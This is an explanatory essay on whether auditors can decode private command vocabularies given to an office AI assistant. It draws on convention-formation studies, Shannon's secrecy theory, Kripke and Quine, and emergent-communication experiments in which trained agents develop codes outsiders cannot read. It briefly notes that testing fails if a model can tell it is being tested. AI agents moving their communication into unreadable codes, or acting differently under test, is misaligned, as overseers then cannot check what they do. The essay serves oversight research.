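The 62% probably overstates how well an auditor would do with "velm". Boyce's readers chose from twelve possible answers, whereas an auditor seldom has a short list of everything the user might have ordered. The players also built their names from English words related to the shapes, such as "ice skater", which gave readers a clue that "velm" doesn't give an auditor. Even with such clues, the readers did worse when a description was unlike those of other groups.

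### What this partner means and what people mean

Speakers seem to know that strangers won't understand their shorthand. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992) replaced the matcher with a newcomer after six rounds. Directors went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again with the new partner. Matchers misunderstood only about 2.3% of the time throughout, so the directors judged well how much detail each partner needed. But if people always started over with each new partner, no shorthand could spread beyond two people.

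Hawkins and colleagues try to explain both facts with a model they call CHAI, for Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference. It treats a speaker as having beliefs at two levels. φₖ is the set of meanings that one partner, k, gives to words, and Θ describes how meanings vary across the whole community. After a conversation with partner k, which provides the evidence Dₖ, the speaker updates both by Bayes' rule:

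P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) · P(φₖ | Θ) · P(Θ)

The first term on the right measures how well a set of meanings accounts for what this partner said and did. The second measures how common those meanings would be in the community, and the third is what the speaker already believed about the community. With a stranger, the speaker has no such evidence and has to rely on what they believe about the community.

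Suppose a director thinks there is a 20% chance that "ghost" is a common name for some figure, and that 90% of people would understand the name if it is common but only 30% if it is unusual. A stranger then has a 42% chance of understanding it. If one partner also uses "ghost" for that figure, the director can be almost certain that this partner will understand it from then on, but the chance for the next stranger rises only to 56%. That chance rises to 72% after a second partner uses the name and to 82% after a third.

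Uncertainty about meanings also explains why first descriptions are long. A speaker in the model weighs the effort of saying extra words against their benefit, which is the logarithm of the probability that the listener will choose the right object. The logarithm makes a confidently wrong listener much worse than one who has to guess. In one simulation with only a square and a circle, the speaker thinks that each of two words has a 55% chance of meaning "square" to the listener. If the speaker says one word, there is a 45% chance that the listener takes it to mean the circle. Saying both words lowers the chance that the listener hears only "circle" to 0.45², or about 20%, because about half the time the two words conflict and the listener has to guess.

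The second word is therefore worth including at first. Once the listener has picked correctly several times, the speaker is confident enough in either word to drop the other. Without feedback, the speaker would remain unsure. This fits a 1992 experiment by Hupet and Chantraine, in which people repeatedly described the same things for an imagined partner who would see the descriptions later, and the descriptions got no shorter.

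To test the model, Hawkins and colleagues put 92 people into 23 groups of four. Each person played with the other three in turn, using the same four tangrams. People shortened their descriptions with each partner and lengthened them again for the next, but their opening descriptions got shorter with every new partner. Players who weren't currently paired also came to use more of the same words. Only the two-level model predicted all of these results. If speakers treated everyone alike, they wouldn't have lengthened their descriptions for a new partner, and if they learned about each partner separately, they would have started from scratch every time.

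On this account, a local name spreads when people use it with several partners in the same community and find that it keeps working. It stays local if only one partner has used it, or if the speaker associates it with a narrower group, as doctors do with terms they use with colleagues but not with patients. Names could spread fairly easily in the experiment because the groups were tiny and everyone met everyone else. In a larger organisation, where most people never work together, names might stay local much longer.

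A private word like "velm" has little chance of spreading, because the user says it only to the assistant. No newcomer needs it explained, so the user never has to go back to the longer wording, which an auditor could read. Researchers who train agents can deliberately introduce unfamiliar partners with a test called cross-play, which pairs agents that were trained separately.

### People rarely choose the same word anyway

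Outsiders would have trouble guessing the right word even if nobody formed private conventions. *The vocabulary problem in human-system communication* (Furnas, Landauer, Gomez and Dumais, 1987) examined the words people spontaneously choose for things they might want from a computer. In all five subject areas it covered, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. A 1983 paper by the same four researchers, quoted by the blogger Durusau, put the agreement between random pairs of people at 10% to 20%.

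Some software accepted only one name for each command. If that name was the designer's favourite word, 80% to 90% of attempts would fail in many common situations, because users would have thought of a different word. Furnas and colleagues recommended unlimited aliasing, which means letting the system accept every word people come up with for the same thing. According to a passage in Durusau, rich lists of alternatives raised success rates by a factor of three to five in simulations and experiments.

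A language model comes close to unlimited aliasing, since it will act on almost any wording. This is convenient for users but makes keyword searches of the logs less reliable. A supervisor who searches for "delete" will miss "bin", "clear out" and "get rid of", all of which the assistant would have understood. Furnas and colleagues weren't studying log searches, so their failure rates don't carry over directly, but the supervisor, like the designer, picks one word and hopes that somebody else picked it too. A log can therefore be hard to search even if it contains no private vocabulary, and an auditor who finds no matches should try other wordings before suspecting a code.

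### Structure that an outsider might use

Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, tested whether learning a private name for one object helps with new objects, which it would not if such names were attached to single objects like people's first names. In each of 151 pairs, each person first described 20 tangrams alone. The pair then played a reference game with ten other tangrams, each resembling two of the first 20. Five of the ten were targets five times each, and the other five only once each. Finally, each person described the original 20 again for their partner, without feedback.

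The partners' descriptions of these figures had become more alike, although they had never discussed them. The more a figure resembled one from the game, the more a player's description resembled the earlier name. The overall change was small, about 0.03 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. It was also unclear how much of the change came from repeating the names, because a statistical comparison favoured a larger change for figures that resembled the repeated targets, but the 95% interval for that difference included zero.

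Ji and colleagues tested partners, not outsiders, so it is a guess that outsiders can use the same pattern. The guess seems reasonable for names based on resemblance, since a reader who knows that a pair calls one upright figure "man" has a fair idea of what they will call a similar one. Outsiders can't do this with the office user's vocabulary, because working out "velm" doesn't help them understand the other seven words.

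Partners also develop shorthand for procedures, which are closer to the instructions an assistant receives. In *Gesturing Toward Abstraction*, Maeda, Wang and colleagues (2026) had people type instructions for a partner to build pairs of block towers. Over four repetitions, accuracy among the 49 pairs of people analyzed rose from 0.88 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect. Mentions of single blocks fell from an average of 7.3 to 3.6, while mentions of whole towers rose from 0.6 to 1.1. One instruction went from "two blocks placed horizontally side by side" to "upside down U". Vocabularies again diverged from pair to pair, but a stranger could probably work out some of what "upside down U" means, since it still describes the shape.

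In a second study, Maeda and colleagues had 40 people work in pairs on real blocks, using augmented reality so that the builder received only the instructor's voice and hand movements. The instructors developed shorthand in both speech and gesture. They tended to introduce a name or gesture for a whole tower near the end of the first exchange and to open later instructions with it. If users of AI systems do the same, the end of a first exchange would be a good place for an auditor to look for a definition. When a tower's position or orientation changed, instructors often expressed the change in speech and gesture together, so someone with only the audio would still notice it. But if a pair had agreed on a gesture for a tower without ever naming it aloud, the transcript would contain no word for that tower.

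## How much must an auditor observe to establish what a command means?

The word "velm" gives no clue to its meaning, unlike "upside down U", so an auditor has to work it out from what happened when the user typed it. One morning's log may be enough if each of the user's eight words always triggers the same action, but even a very long log may not be enough if a word's effect can depend on circumstances or change over time.

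### Eight words and eight actions

Suppose the assistant can do eight things with a file, such as archive, delete, copy or send it, and the user has one invented word for each. The first word could mean any of the eight actions, the second any of the remaining seven, and so on, which gives 8 × 7 × ... × 1 = 40,320 possible glossaries. A bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no answer that halves the possibilities. Since 2 to the power of 15.3 is about 40,320, the auditor needs about 15.3 bits to identify the right glossary.

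If the log records each word next to the action that followed, the auditor soon has enough information to work out the glossary. The entry "velm, file archived" rules out every glossary in which "velm" means something else, leaving 5,040 possibilities. Once the auditor has seen seven different words with their actions, only one action remains for the eighth.

Seeing seven different words takes more than seven entries, because the user repeats some. If all eight words are equally common, the first entry is always new. Each later entry then has a 7 in 8 chance of showing a second word, so the auditor waits 8/7 entries for it on average, then 8/6 for a third, and so on up to the seventh:

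1 + 8/7 + 8/6 + 8/5 + 8/4 + 8/3 + 8/2 ≈ 13.7

An auditor therefore needs to see about 14 uses, on average, to work out the code. If the user might have two words for the same action, the auditor can't infer the last word by elimination and must see it used too, which raises the average to about 22. Either way, an auditor with a good log of actions can easily work out a small private vocabulary.

### Rare words and rare situations

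People use some words more often than others. A word that accounts for one command in 1,000 has a 37% chance of not appearing in a log of 1,000 commands (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times), and about the same chance of appearing exactly once. An auditor would need about 3,000 commands to bring the chance of missing the word below 5%.

A word that never appears in a complete log can't explain anything that happened in the period the log covers, though it still matters if the company wants to know what the assistant might do next. A word that appears once is harder to interpret, because the auditor has no other use to compare it to, and that one use may concern the missing contract. Single occurrences are common when people choose their own wording. Wang and colleagues report that most of the phrases and actions in their block game, SHRDLURN, appeared only once.

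Codebreakers had a similar problem with the ciphered letters of Mary, Queen of Scots. Discover Magazine recounts that one symbol first appeared after the French for "about the upcoming arrival". The next word would normally be "de" (of), but "deça" (over here) was also possible, and the codebreakers settled on "de" only after looking at other uses of the symbol.

A common word can also have rare effects. Suppose the effect of "velm" can depend on three yes-or-no features: whether the user owns the file, whether it is confidential, and whether the office is open. These combine into eight situations, and the word could trigger any of eight actions in each. So this one word has 8⁸, or 16,777,216, possible meanings. That is 24 bits of uncertainty, more than for the whole vocabulary in the simple case.

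An auditor who can run tests needs far fewer of them than the number of possible meanings suggests. Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) explains why with a puzzle about 27 coins, one of which is slightly light. Three weighings on a balance are enough to find it, because each weighing can narrow the search to a third of the remaining coins. In general, the number of tests needed is about the total uncertainty divided by the information each test reveals. A trial of "velm" has eight possible outcomes and so reveals up to three bits, so eight trials, one in each situation, will settle all 24 bits.

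An auditor who can only read the log has to wait for the situations to come up. Eight words in eight situations make 64 combinations. If all of them were equally common, it would take about 304 commands on average to see every one, but some may come up only once a year. The tester's eight trials are also enough only if somebody knows which three features matter. With ten features there would be 1,024 situations, and the auditor may still not have thought of the feature that matters.

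### Different meanings with the same result

An entry in the office log can fit two meanings of a command, just as an accepted picture in SHRDLURN could fit two readings of "remove red". Whenever the finance department can't open the archive folder, "archive this file" and "hide this file from finance" lead to the same entry.

Suppose the two readings give different results for one file in 50. A log of 14 uses, enough to establish the whole vocabulary in the simple case, then has a 75% chance of containing no such file. If no such file came up in the period the log covers, even a log ten times as detailed wouldn't show which reading is right. A tester can find out with one trial, using a file whose archive folder is open to finance. But the tester has to think of the second reading first, and the log contains no hint of it.

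### Meanings that change

Everything above assumes that every use of a word is evidence about the same meaning, but in Mary's letters the same symbol could have more than one meaning. Her secretaries worked with several ciphers at once, one for each correspondent, and the ciphers shared many symbols. In *What Encryption Errors Can Reveal*, Biermann, Tomokiyo and Lasry compared her letters to Michel de Castelnau, the French ambassador in England, with the cipher she had agreed with him. In one spelling of "necessaire", a secretary used the same symbol correctly for "s" and mistakenly for "i", its meaning in the cipher for James Beaton, her ambassador in Paris. The researchers counted 2,740 suspected mix-ups of this kind in 57 letters, or 1.55% of about 176,900 symbols.

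The mistakes also helped Biermann and colleagues date a change of cipher. Mix-ups from the Beaton cipher almost disappear after 3 July 1583, and different ones begin. The researchers suspected that Mary and Beaton had switched ciphers, and found that the new mistakes matched a cipher that survives in three letters from 1586. One of these mistakes was a symbol for "tout" (all) that had no meaning in Castelnau's cipher. Mary used it when she wrote about disavowing "all this", but a copy of the letter leaked at the time has only "this", apparently because Castelnau's secretaries couldn't read the symbol and left it out.

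Biermann and colleagues could date the switch because they had letters from before and after it. An office log may contain less evidence. Suppose it shows that "velm" archived a file in January and deleted one in June, but the March entry records only the word. The meaning could have changed before or after March. One use from late February and another from early April might settle which, but a thousand more from the previous year would not.

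### Text without actions

That March entry shows the auditor a word but no action. If the whole log is like this, perhaps because the company kept the chat but deleted the file system's records, the auditor is like a codebreaker with an intercepted message. Shannon calculated how much text a codebreaker needs.

In a simple substitution cipher, the sender replaces each letter with another, always in the same way. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys. Most strings of letters aren't English, so a wrong key usually turns the message into gibberish, and a codebreaker can rule it out. Shannon calls this property of English redundancy and puts it at about 0.7 decimal digits per letter, half of what a letter could carry if every string were possible. Each additional letter therefore eliminates about four in five of the remaining wrong keys, since 10^−0.7 is about 0.2.

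The unicity distance is the length of text at which only one plausible solution is left. It is roughly

U ≈ H(K) / D

where H(K) is the logarithm of the number of keys, if all are equally likely, and D is the redundancy per letter. For the full alphabet this gives 26.6 / 0.7, or 38 letters. The true figure is lower, because a short message doesn't contain every letter, and the codebreaker needn't know the substitutes for letters that aren't there. With this correction Shannon gets about 27 letters, and he reports that experiments put the figure between 20 and 30. The lecture notes *Information Theory* (2005) do a similar correction in a few lines. A 30-letter message contains about 14 different letters, so the part of the key in use has 26 × 25 × … × 13 possibilities, or 59.5 bits. At a redundancy of 2.7 bits per letter, the codebreaker needs about 22 letters.

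A solution can be readable but wrong if the text is shorter than this. Shannon demonstrates it with a cipher that has only 26 keys, each of which moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. His message begins with "creas", from the middle of "increases". After four letters, the wrong solution "pern" has a probability of 63% and the right one, "crea", has 37%. The fifth letter rules out "pern". Shannon calls a solution "highly suspicious" if the text is no longer than the unicity distance. He gives the supposed Bacon ciphers in Shakespeare as a case where analysts may have read a solution into their material.

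A codebook, which replaces whole words, takes far more text to break. Shannon explicitly excludes codes from his formula, so applying it here is an extrapolation, but it gives an idea of the scale. A codebook for 1,000 words has 1,000! possible keys, or about 8,530 bits, compared with 88 bits for the alphabet. A word from a list of 1,000 can carry about 10 bits. If half of that is redundant, as with letters, each word of text removes about 5 bits of uncertainty about the key, so the codebreaker needs some 1,700 words, compared with about 27 letters, or five or six words, for the substitution cipher.

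The codebreaker can ignore entries that don't appear in the text, which lowers the figure somewhat. But many of the others will appear only once, leaving only the surrounding words as evidence of their meaning. The codebreakers who read Mary's letters recovered the symbols for single letters first, then those for common words, and finally those for names, places and months.

The office assistant's log could be harder to decipher than any codebook. If the user gives all eight commands equally often and in no particular order, the log has zero redundancy, and no amount of text is enough to establish what a command means. Each of the 40,320 possible glossaries turns the log into an equally plausible record of a day's work. Shannon calls a secrecy system ideal if it leaves several solutions open no matter how much text the codebreaker has.

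Real users have habits, which can help an auditor work out what their words mean. Suppose a user has one word for archiving and another for deleting, and the auditor knows that the user archives files twice as often as they delete them. If the log contains "velm" six times and the other word three times, the odds that "velm" means "archive" are 2⁶ to 2³, or 8 to 1. But the auditor has to learn the user's habits from another source, and a user with something to hide may have been deleting more than usual.

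Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, examine the same problem for whales, whose calls researchers can record but have no translations for. They use three Welsh sentences about which animal eats which ("bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog") to show how text alone can reveal meaning. A reader who knows no Welsh also has four English sentences, which say that sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small crustaceans). "Bwytaodd" appears in every Welsh sentence and "eat" in every English one, so they probably match. Only one English sentence mentions the same animal twice, so "siarc" is probably "shark". "Bwytaodd siarc eog" then matches "sharks eat salmon", which makes "eog" "salmon" and "bennog", which salmon eat, "herring".

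In one of their mathematical models, the translator's error rate is at most some constant times

ln |Θ| / (α · min(m, |T|))

Here |Θ| is the number of possible translators, m is the number of texts the listener has collected, |T| is the number of different texts in the language, and α is the share of conceivable texts that are nonsense in both languages. The text required grows with the logarithm of the number of translators, so squaring that number only doubles the requirement. This is encouraging for translating whale communication, if whales produce many different texts. But once m exceeds |T|, collecting more texts no longer improves the bound, and a log of one-word commands contains only eight different texts.

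In a second model, based on networks like the one in the Welsh example, errors can remain even with unlimited text. If two animals ate the same things and had the same predators, nobody could use sentences about who eats whom to tell which name belonged to which animal. Goldwasser and colleagues find that such ambiguities become rare as the network gets richer. They stress that neither model is meant to describe real language accurately.

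An auditor can therefore learn more from a few known actions than from a large amount of text. Shannon proposed an "acid test" for ciphers with small keys, based on how hard it is to recover the key from a short message and its encrypted version, and the eight-word code fails it immediately. If the archive server kept its own timestamps, an auditor could match them to the words in the chat and would be back in the easy case after about 14 matches.

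### Checking a glossary

If the user hands over a glossary for the eight words, the auditor only has to check that glossary instead of searching through 40,320 possible ones. A false one-to-one glossary has at least two wrong entries, because giving one word another's meaning leaves the other word with the wrong meaning too. An auditor who tests four of the words at random will miss a single swap 21% of the time, but testing any seven is certain to reveal it.

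This assumes that each word does the same thing every time. If a word might occasionally do something else, the tester needs to know how often. Suppose "velm" departs from its glossary entry with probability p on each trial. The chance that n independent trials all go as written is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a deviation, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the deviation rate is below about 1%, because a rate of 1% or more would produce 300 such trials in a row less than 5% of the time.

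A limit of 1% may not be reassuring, because it allows up to 100 deviations a year for an assistant that carries out 10,000 commands. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean trials. If the tester divides 300 trials evenly among eight words, each word gets only 37 or 38, and the limit for any single word is about 8%. One deviation in 300 trials raises the overall limit to about 1.6%, but a tester who sees "velm" delete a file will probably care more about the cause than the new limit.

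The limit also applies only to the mix of situations that the tester sampled. Suppose "velm" deletes every file that belongs to a colleague, and such files make up 2% of real use. In 300 trials drawn at random from real use, the tester would have a 99.8% chance of seeing at least one deletion. If the tester ran all 300 trials on their own files, they would see no deletions, and the rule would still give a limit of 1%. The trials must also be independent. If the software always responds to the same input in the same way, archiving the same dummy file 300 times amounts to one trial. More trials also don't help if the model can tell it is being tested.

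### Kripke's and Quine's doubts

More or better-chosen data would help with most of these problems. But according to two well-known philosophical arguments, some uncertainty about meaning would remain even if the auditor had all possible data.

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that this person has always used "plus" to mean a different operation, "quus", which gives the ordinary sum if both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. By that rule, the answer should be 5. All the person's earlier sums fit both operations. Defining addition as counting two heaps together doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way. On the sceptic's argument, even a complete record of everything the person has done and thought would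 contain no fact that shows they meant "plus" and not "quus". Similarly, even if "velm" has only ever archived files, it could mean "archive this file until the end of 2027, and delete it after that".

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagines a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit parts" or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at one of these also points at the others. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as before won't settle the meaning, because the linguist also has to translate "same", and can adjust that translation to fit any of the three meanings. Quine concludes that incompatible translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them right.

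Quine's kind of ambiguity is mostly harmless in an audit. Whether "velm" means "archive this file" or "archive all the undetached parts of this file", the contract ends up in the same folder in every possible case. Kripke's alternatives eventually lead to different results, so a trial can expose them. To check the rule about 2027, for example, a tester can set the clock on a test machine forward. An auditor with enough data could therefore rule out any single rival meaning that has a different effect. The philosophical problem is that there are infinitely many rivals, and no finite set of trials eliminates all of them. If Kripke's sceptic is right, there isn't even a fact about which meaning the user had in mind. Real audits run into trouble much earlier, over words that occur only once, situations nobody tried and changes whose dates nobody recorded.

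Inspecting the model might help predict what it will do with "velm" next year, but it wouldn't establish whether that is what the user meant. The same reasoning appears in Kripke's reply to the objection that a machine, unlike a person, contains a program that fixes what it will do. He argues that real machines break down, and that which behaviour counts as a breakdown depends on what the designer intended.

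### Habits and simple rules

In practice, nobody takes "quus" seriously. People can learn words from a handful of examples because they share habits that rule out most possible meanings in advance. In a 1988 study by Markman and Wachtel, children who already knew a name for an object took a second name to refer to something new. Wang and colleagues imitated this habit in the second layer of their program.

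Kripke's answer to the sceptic also relies on shared practice. On his account, people say that someone means addition by "plus" if that person's answers generally agree with those others would give. The auditor of a private vocabulary has no such community to check against, only the assistant, whose behaviour is part of what they are investigating.

An auditor can still save a great deal of work by assuming that the user's rules are simple. Of the 16.8 million meanings that "velm" could have with three features, only 176 depend on at most one feature. Eight of these ignore the situation, and 168 respond to a single feature (three possible features, times eight actions if the answer is yes, times seven different actions if it is no). The auditor can start with two trials, one on the user's own non-confidential file during office hours and one with all three features reversed. If "velm" archives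 both files, the only simple rule left is plain "archive", because a rule that responded to one feature would have produced different actions in the two trials. Without the assumption of simplicity, 262,144 meanings would still fit.

Shannon notes that a codebreaker's initial guesses about which keys are likely rarely matter much unless they are wildly wrong, because each letter of text eliminates so many wrong keys. After two trials, however, the auditor's conclusion still depends almost entirely on the initial assumption. That assumption is reasonable for a user who invented "velm" to save typing, since exceptions are a nuisance to remember. But a user could also tell the assistant, in one sentence, that "velm" means "archive" except for colleagues' non-confidential files, which it should delete, and "velm" would still pass both trials.

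## What codes do learning agents invent among themselves?

Two programs that train together can develop signals that nobody can explain, whereas the auditor of "velm" can at least ask the user what the word was supposed to mean. Researchers call this process emergent communication. Most of the evidence comes from small games, in which the codes often work almost perfectly between programs that trained together but fail with any others.

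### Two kinds of file and two signals

The philosopher David Lewis described the basic game in *Convention* (1969). A sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, which has no meaning at the start. A receiver sees only the signal and chooses an action, and both players win if the action suits the state.

Suppose two office programs play this game. The sender sees whether a file is due for archiving or deletion, which are equally likely. It sends either "velm" or "brask", and the receiver then archives or deletes the file. Each program has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action it might take. In *Why Are Parsing Actions for Understanding Message Hierarchies Not Random?*, Kato, Ueda and Miyao (2025) write the sender's policy as S(M | X), the probability of each message given the state, and the receiver's as R(X | M), the probability of each guess about the state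 given the message. Both programs get a reward R of 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

With two states and two signals, four numbers describe both policies. The sender uses "velm" with probability p for a file due for archiving and with probability q for one due for deletion. The receiver archives the file with probability r after "velm" and with probability s after "brask". The chance that a round succeeds works out as

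J = ½ + ½ (p − q)(r − s)

The first bracket measures how much the sender's signal depends on the file, and the second measures how much the receiver's action depends on the signal. J reaches 1 under two equally good codes. "Velm" means "archive" if both brackets are 1 and "delete" if both are −1.

The programs learn by a rule called REINFORCE. After each round, each program adjusts its own parameters θ:

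θ ← θ + η · R · ∇ log π(action | what the program saw)

Here π is the program's own policy and η is the step size. The last term is the direction to change θ to make the action the program just took more likely. With rewards of 1 and 0, a successful round makes both programs more likely to repeat what they did, and a failed round changes nothing. Each program can be updated without access to the other's internals.

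Suppose all four probabilities start at 0.5, each comes from its own score through the formula 1 / (1 + e^−score), and η is 1, which is far larger than researchers would normally use. The first file should be archived. By chance, the sender picks "velm" and the receiver archives the file, so both get the reward. The rule raises p and r from 0.50 to 0.62 and leaves q and s unchanged. The chance of success is now just under 51%.

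The second file is due for deletion. If the sender picks "velm", the receiver will probably archive the file, and the round will fail. "Brask" gives an even chance of success. If the sender picks "brask" and the receiver deletes the file, q and s fall to 0.38, and the chance of success rises to 53%. The more one program favours this code, the more often the other is rewarded for using it. By the time p and r are at 0.88 and q and s are at 0.12, the programs succeed 79% of the time, and their success rate continues to rise towards 100%.

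In the first round, the sender was just as likely to pick "brask". If the receiver had archived the file anyway, p would have fallen to 0.38 and s would have risen to 0.62. Both brackets would then be negative, the chance of success would be the same as before, and "velm" would be starting to mean "delete". Luck can still reverse a small lead like this, but each further success makes a reversal less likely.

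An auditor who has only the programs' source code and the reward rule can't work out what "velm" means, because repeating the training with different random numbers produces the opposite code about half the time. With eight states and eight signals, there are 40,320 equally good codes, the same as the number of possible glossaries for the user's eight words. The auditor needs the trained programs, a record of what they did, or the exact random numbers from the original training.

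Training can also fail to produce a code. If p equals q and r equals s, the signals carry no information, and neither program can improve its chances by changing only its own habits. Economists have long known that games of this kind have some stable outcomes with a precise language, some with a vague one and some with none.

### Symbols for pictures

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, tried the game with neural networks and photographs of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars, from 20 broader categories. In each round, both networks received the same two pictures, but only the sender's input identified the target. The sender sent one symbol from a set of 10 or 100, and both networks won if the receiver picked the target. After 50,000 training games, the networks succeeded at least 99% of the time in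 every version.

The codes depended heavily on how Lazaridou and colleagues built the sender. A sender designed to compare the two pictures feature by feature used up to 58 of the 100 symbols, while a more generic one used only two. Those two symbols seemed to correspond roughly to living and non-living things, but that distinction alone can't explain the networks' 99% success rate, because many pairs must have shown two living things or two non-living ones. More likely, each symbol meant something like "the picture with more of this property", so a glossary that listed them as "living" and "non-living" would look sensible but often be wrong.

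To see whether the symbols matched human categories, Lazaridou and colleagues grouped the objects by the symbol the sender used most often for each. They measured purity, the share of objects that belong to the most common category in their group. Purity was 46% for the 58-symbol code, 27 percentage points above chance, and about 20% for the two-symbol codes.

The sender then spent half its training learning the ordinary names of 100 objects. Purity rose to 70%, and many symbols now corresponded to English words. In a further test, mostly with pictures of objects outside those 100, people who saw the sender's word and the two pictures chose the target 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. All ten people who saw "dolphin" correctly chose a picture of the sea. The code became partly readable because part of the training rewarded human names, which the game alone did not.

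### When a code has reusable parts

A code is compositional if its messages are built from parts that keep their meanings, as "red" does in "red square" and "red circle". An outsider can learn such a code much faster, because learning a few parts is enough to understand many messages. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017) found that agents usually didn't develop compositional codes by themselves, although several papers of the time reported that they did.

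Kottur and colleagues' game had 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles. An answering agent saw one object. A questioning agent had to find out two of its properties, such as colour and shape, by asking two one-symbol questions, each of which got a one-symbol answer. Both agents received 1 point if the final guess was right and lost 10 if it was wrong. The researchers trained the agents on 80% of the objects and kept the rest for a test.

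With 64 symbols each, the agents solved every training case, but the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and used its two answers together as a code for the object. A filled red triangle could be 14 followed by 31, or 40 followed by 1. The agents had no codes for new objects, and got both properties right only 25.6% of the time on those.

Kottur and colleagues next cut the vocabularies to 3 question symbols, enough for one per property, and 12 answer symbols, enough for one per value. The agents still gave the same answer symbol different meanings in different rounds and for different tasks. They developed a compositional code only when the answering agent was limited to 4 symbols and lost its memory after each question, so it couldn't tell the first round from the second.

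In the resulting code, the agents used Y to ask for the shape and X to ask for the colour. For a filled red square, the answering agent replied 2 to Y, meaning "square", and 4 to X, meaning "red". The agents now got both properties right for 74.4% of the new objects. An answer's meaning still depended on the question, since 1 meant "triangle" after Y and "blue" after X, but it was consistent for each question. With a glossary of 3 entries for the questions and 12 for the answers, an auditor could read conversations about objects that had never come up before.

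The reward did not favor this code until the other codes stopped working. Giving each training object its own serial number earned the same reward, and there are many more ways to assign serial numbers than to build an orderly language.

### Long messages for common meanings

People shorten the names of things they mention often. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) found in *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* that neural networks can do the reverse and give common things longer names. In their experiment, one network, the sender, used a string of symbols to identify one of 1,000 items to another network, the receiver. As with words in a human language, some items were far more common than others. The most common came up 13% of the time, and the rarest a thousand times less often. In the runs they analysed, the receiver identified over 99% of the items.

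The networks could use up to 30 symbols per message and used nearly all 30, with the longest messages going to the most common items. The next table gives average lengths, weighted by how often each item or word occurs, for networks with an alphabet of 40 symbols. The natural language samples that Chaabouni and colleagues used had alphabets of 30 symbols for English and 59 for Arabic.

| Code | Average length |
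|---|---|
| The networks' own code | 29.40 |
| The networks' code with a penalty for length | 7.22 |
| English | 3.68 |
| Arabic | 3.14 |
| The shortest possible code | 2.29 |

Chaabouni and colleagues traced the long messages to the receiver. Untrained senders had no preference for length, but long messages produced more distinct patterns inside untrained receivers, so they were easier to tell apart. Talking for longer takes a person time and breath, but nothing discouraged these senders from using extra symbols. Once the researchers added a small penalty for every symbol, the most common items got the shortest messages. The penalty also made training fail more often, and a large enough one stopped the networks from developing a working code.

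An auditor who assumed that common commands have short names would therefore misread such a log. Whether agents invent a compact code also depends on their training. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a tendency towards minimal, efficient signals as a defining characteristic of these systems, which may be true where agents are penalised for sending messages but isn't true in general.

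### What later work changed

These experiments are now old, and some of their results are due to their small scale. The simulations of the 1990s and early 2000s were mostly about the origins of human language. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey by Peters and colleagues, cites both that work and the neural-network games that followed. Researchers have since studied more systematically which features of a game make the resulting code resemble a human language.

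Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language*, point out that vocabularies in the field are often tiny. Of eight systems they had surveyed earlier, only one used more than 70 symbols. Citing their 2024 review of the field's applications, they say that the usefulness of these codes often depends on how much they resemble human language. To find out how close a simple signalling game could get, they ran more than 1,100 trials, varying settings such as the size of the networks and vocabulary, the number of properties per object, and the number of wrong answers the receiver had to reject.

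They scored each code by training a small language model on 15 million symbols of it, then giving the model a limited amount of text in a human language and measuring how well it predicted more of that language. A code that prepares the model well must share statistical patterns with human languages. The best codes came from games with objects that had many features and a vocabulary of around 10,000 symbols, of which the networks used about 1,000. These codes prepared the model better than any earlier emergent code in the comparison, and better than a sample of Hindi. But Hindi is an outlier on this test, and the codes did much worse than Mandarin, French and Arabic.

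Success on this test doesn't make a code readable. The language model can learn which symbols tend to occur together without any information about what they stand for, and the experimenters don't need that information either. Boldt and Mortensen also found that even their best codes lacked the typical distribution of human vocabulary, in which a few words are very common and many are rare.

Kato and colleagues give another reason not to generalise from simple games, which can make a strange way of reading messages look adequate. In an earlier experiment that used simple lists of properties as meanings, receivers that grouped a message's symbols at random had interpreted messages surprisingly well. When Kato and colleagues replaced the lists with nested brackets of several types, where the order of opening and closing matters, receivers that grouped symbols at random tended to do worse than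 the others.

### The Facebook negotiators

The best-known language invented by machines came from a pair of Facebook chatbots. Mike Lewis, Denis Yarats and colleagues described the project in *Deal or No Deal?* (2017). Two players had to divide a few books, hats and balls, and each had a private list of the items' values. The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a neural network to imitate them. They then used reinforcement learning to train it to win more points while negotiating with another copy of the imitating network.

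They kept that second copy fixed because, according to the paper, the language drifted away from human language when they updated both agents. The reward counted only points, so nothing in it favoured proper English once both agents could change. Facebook wanted bots that could negotiate with people, and a fixed partner that still talked like a person helped keep the other agent understandable.

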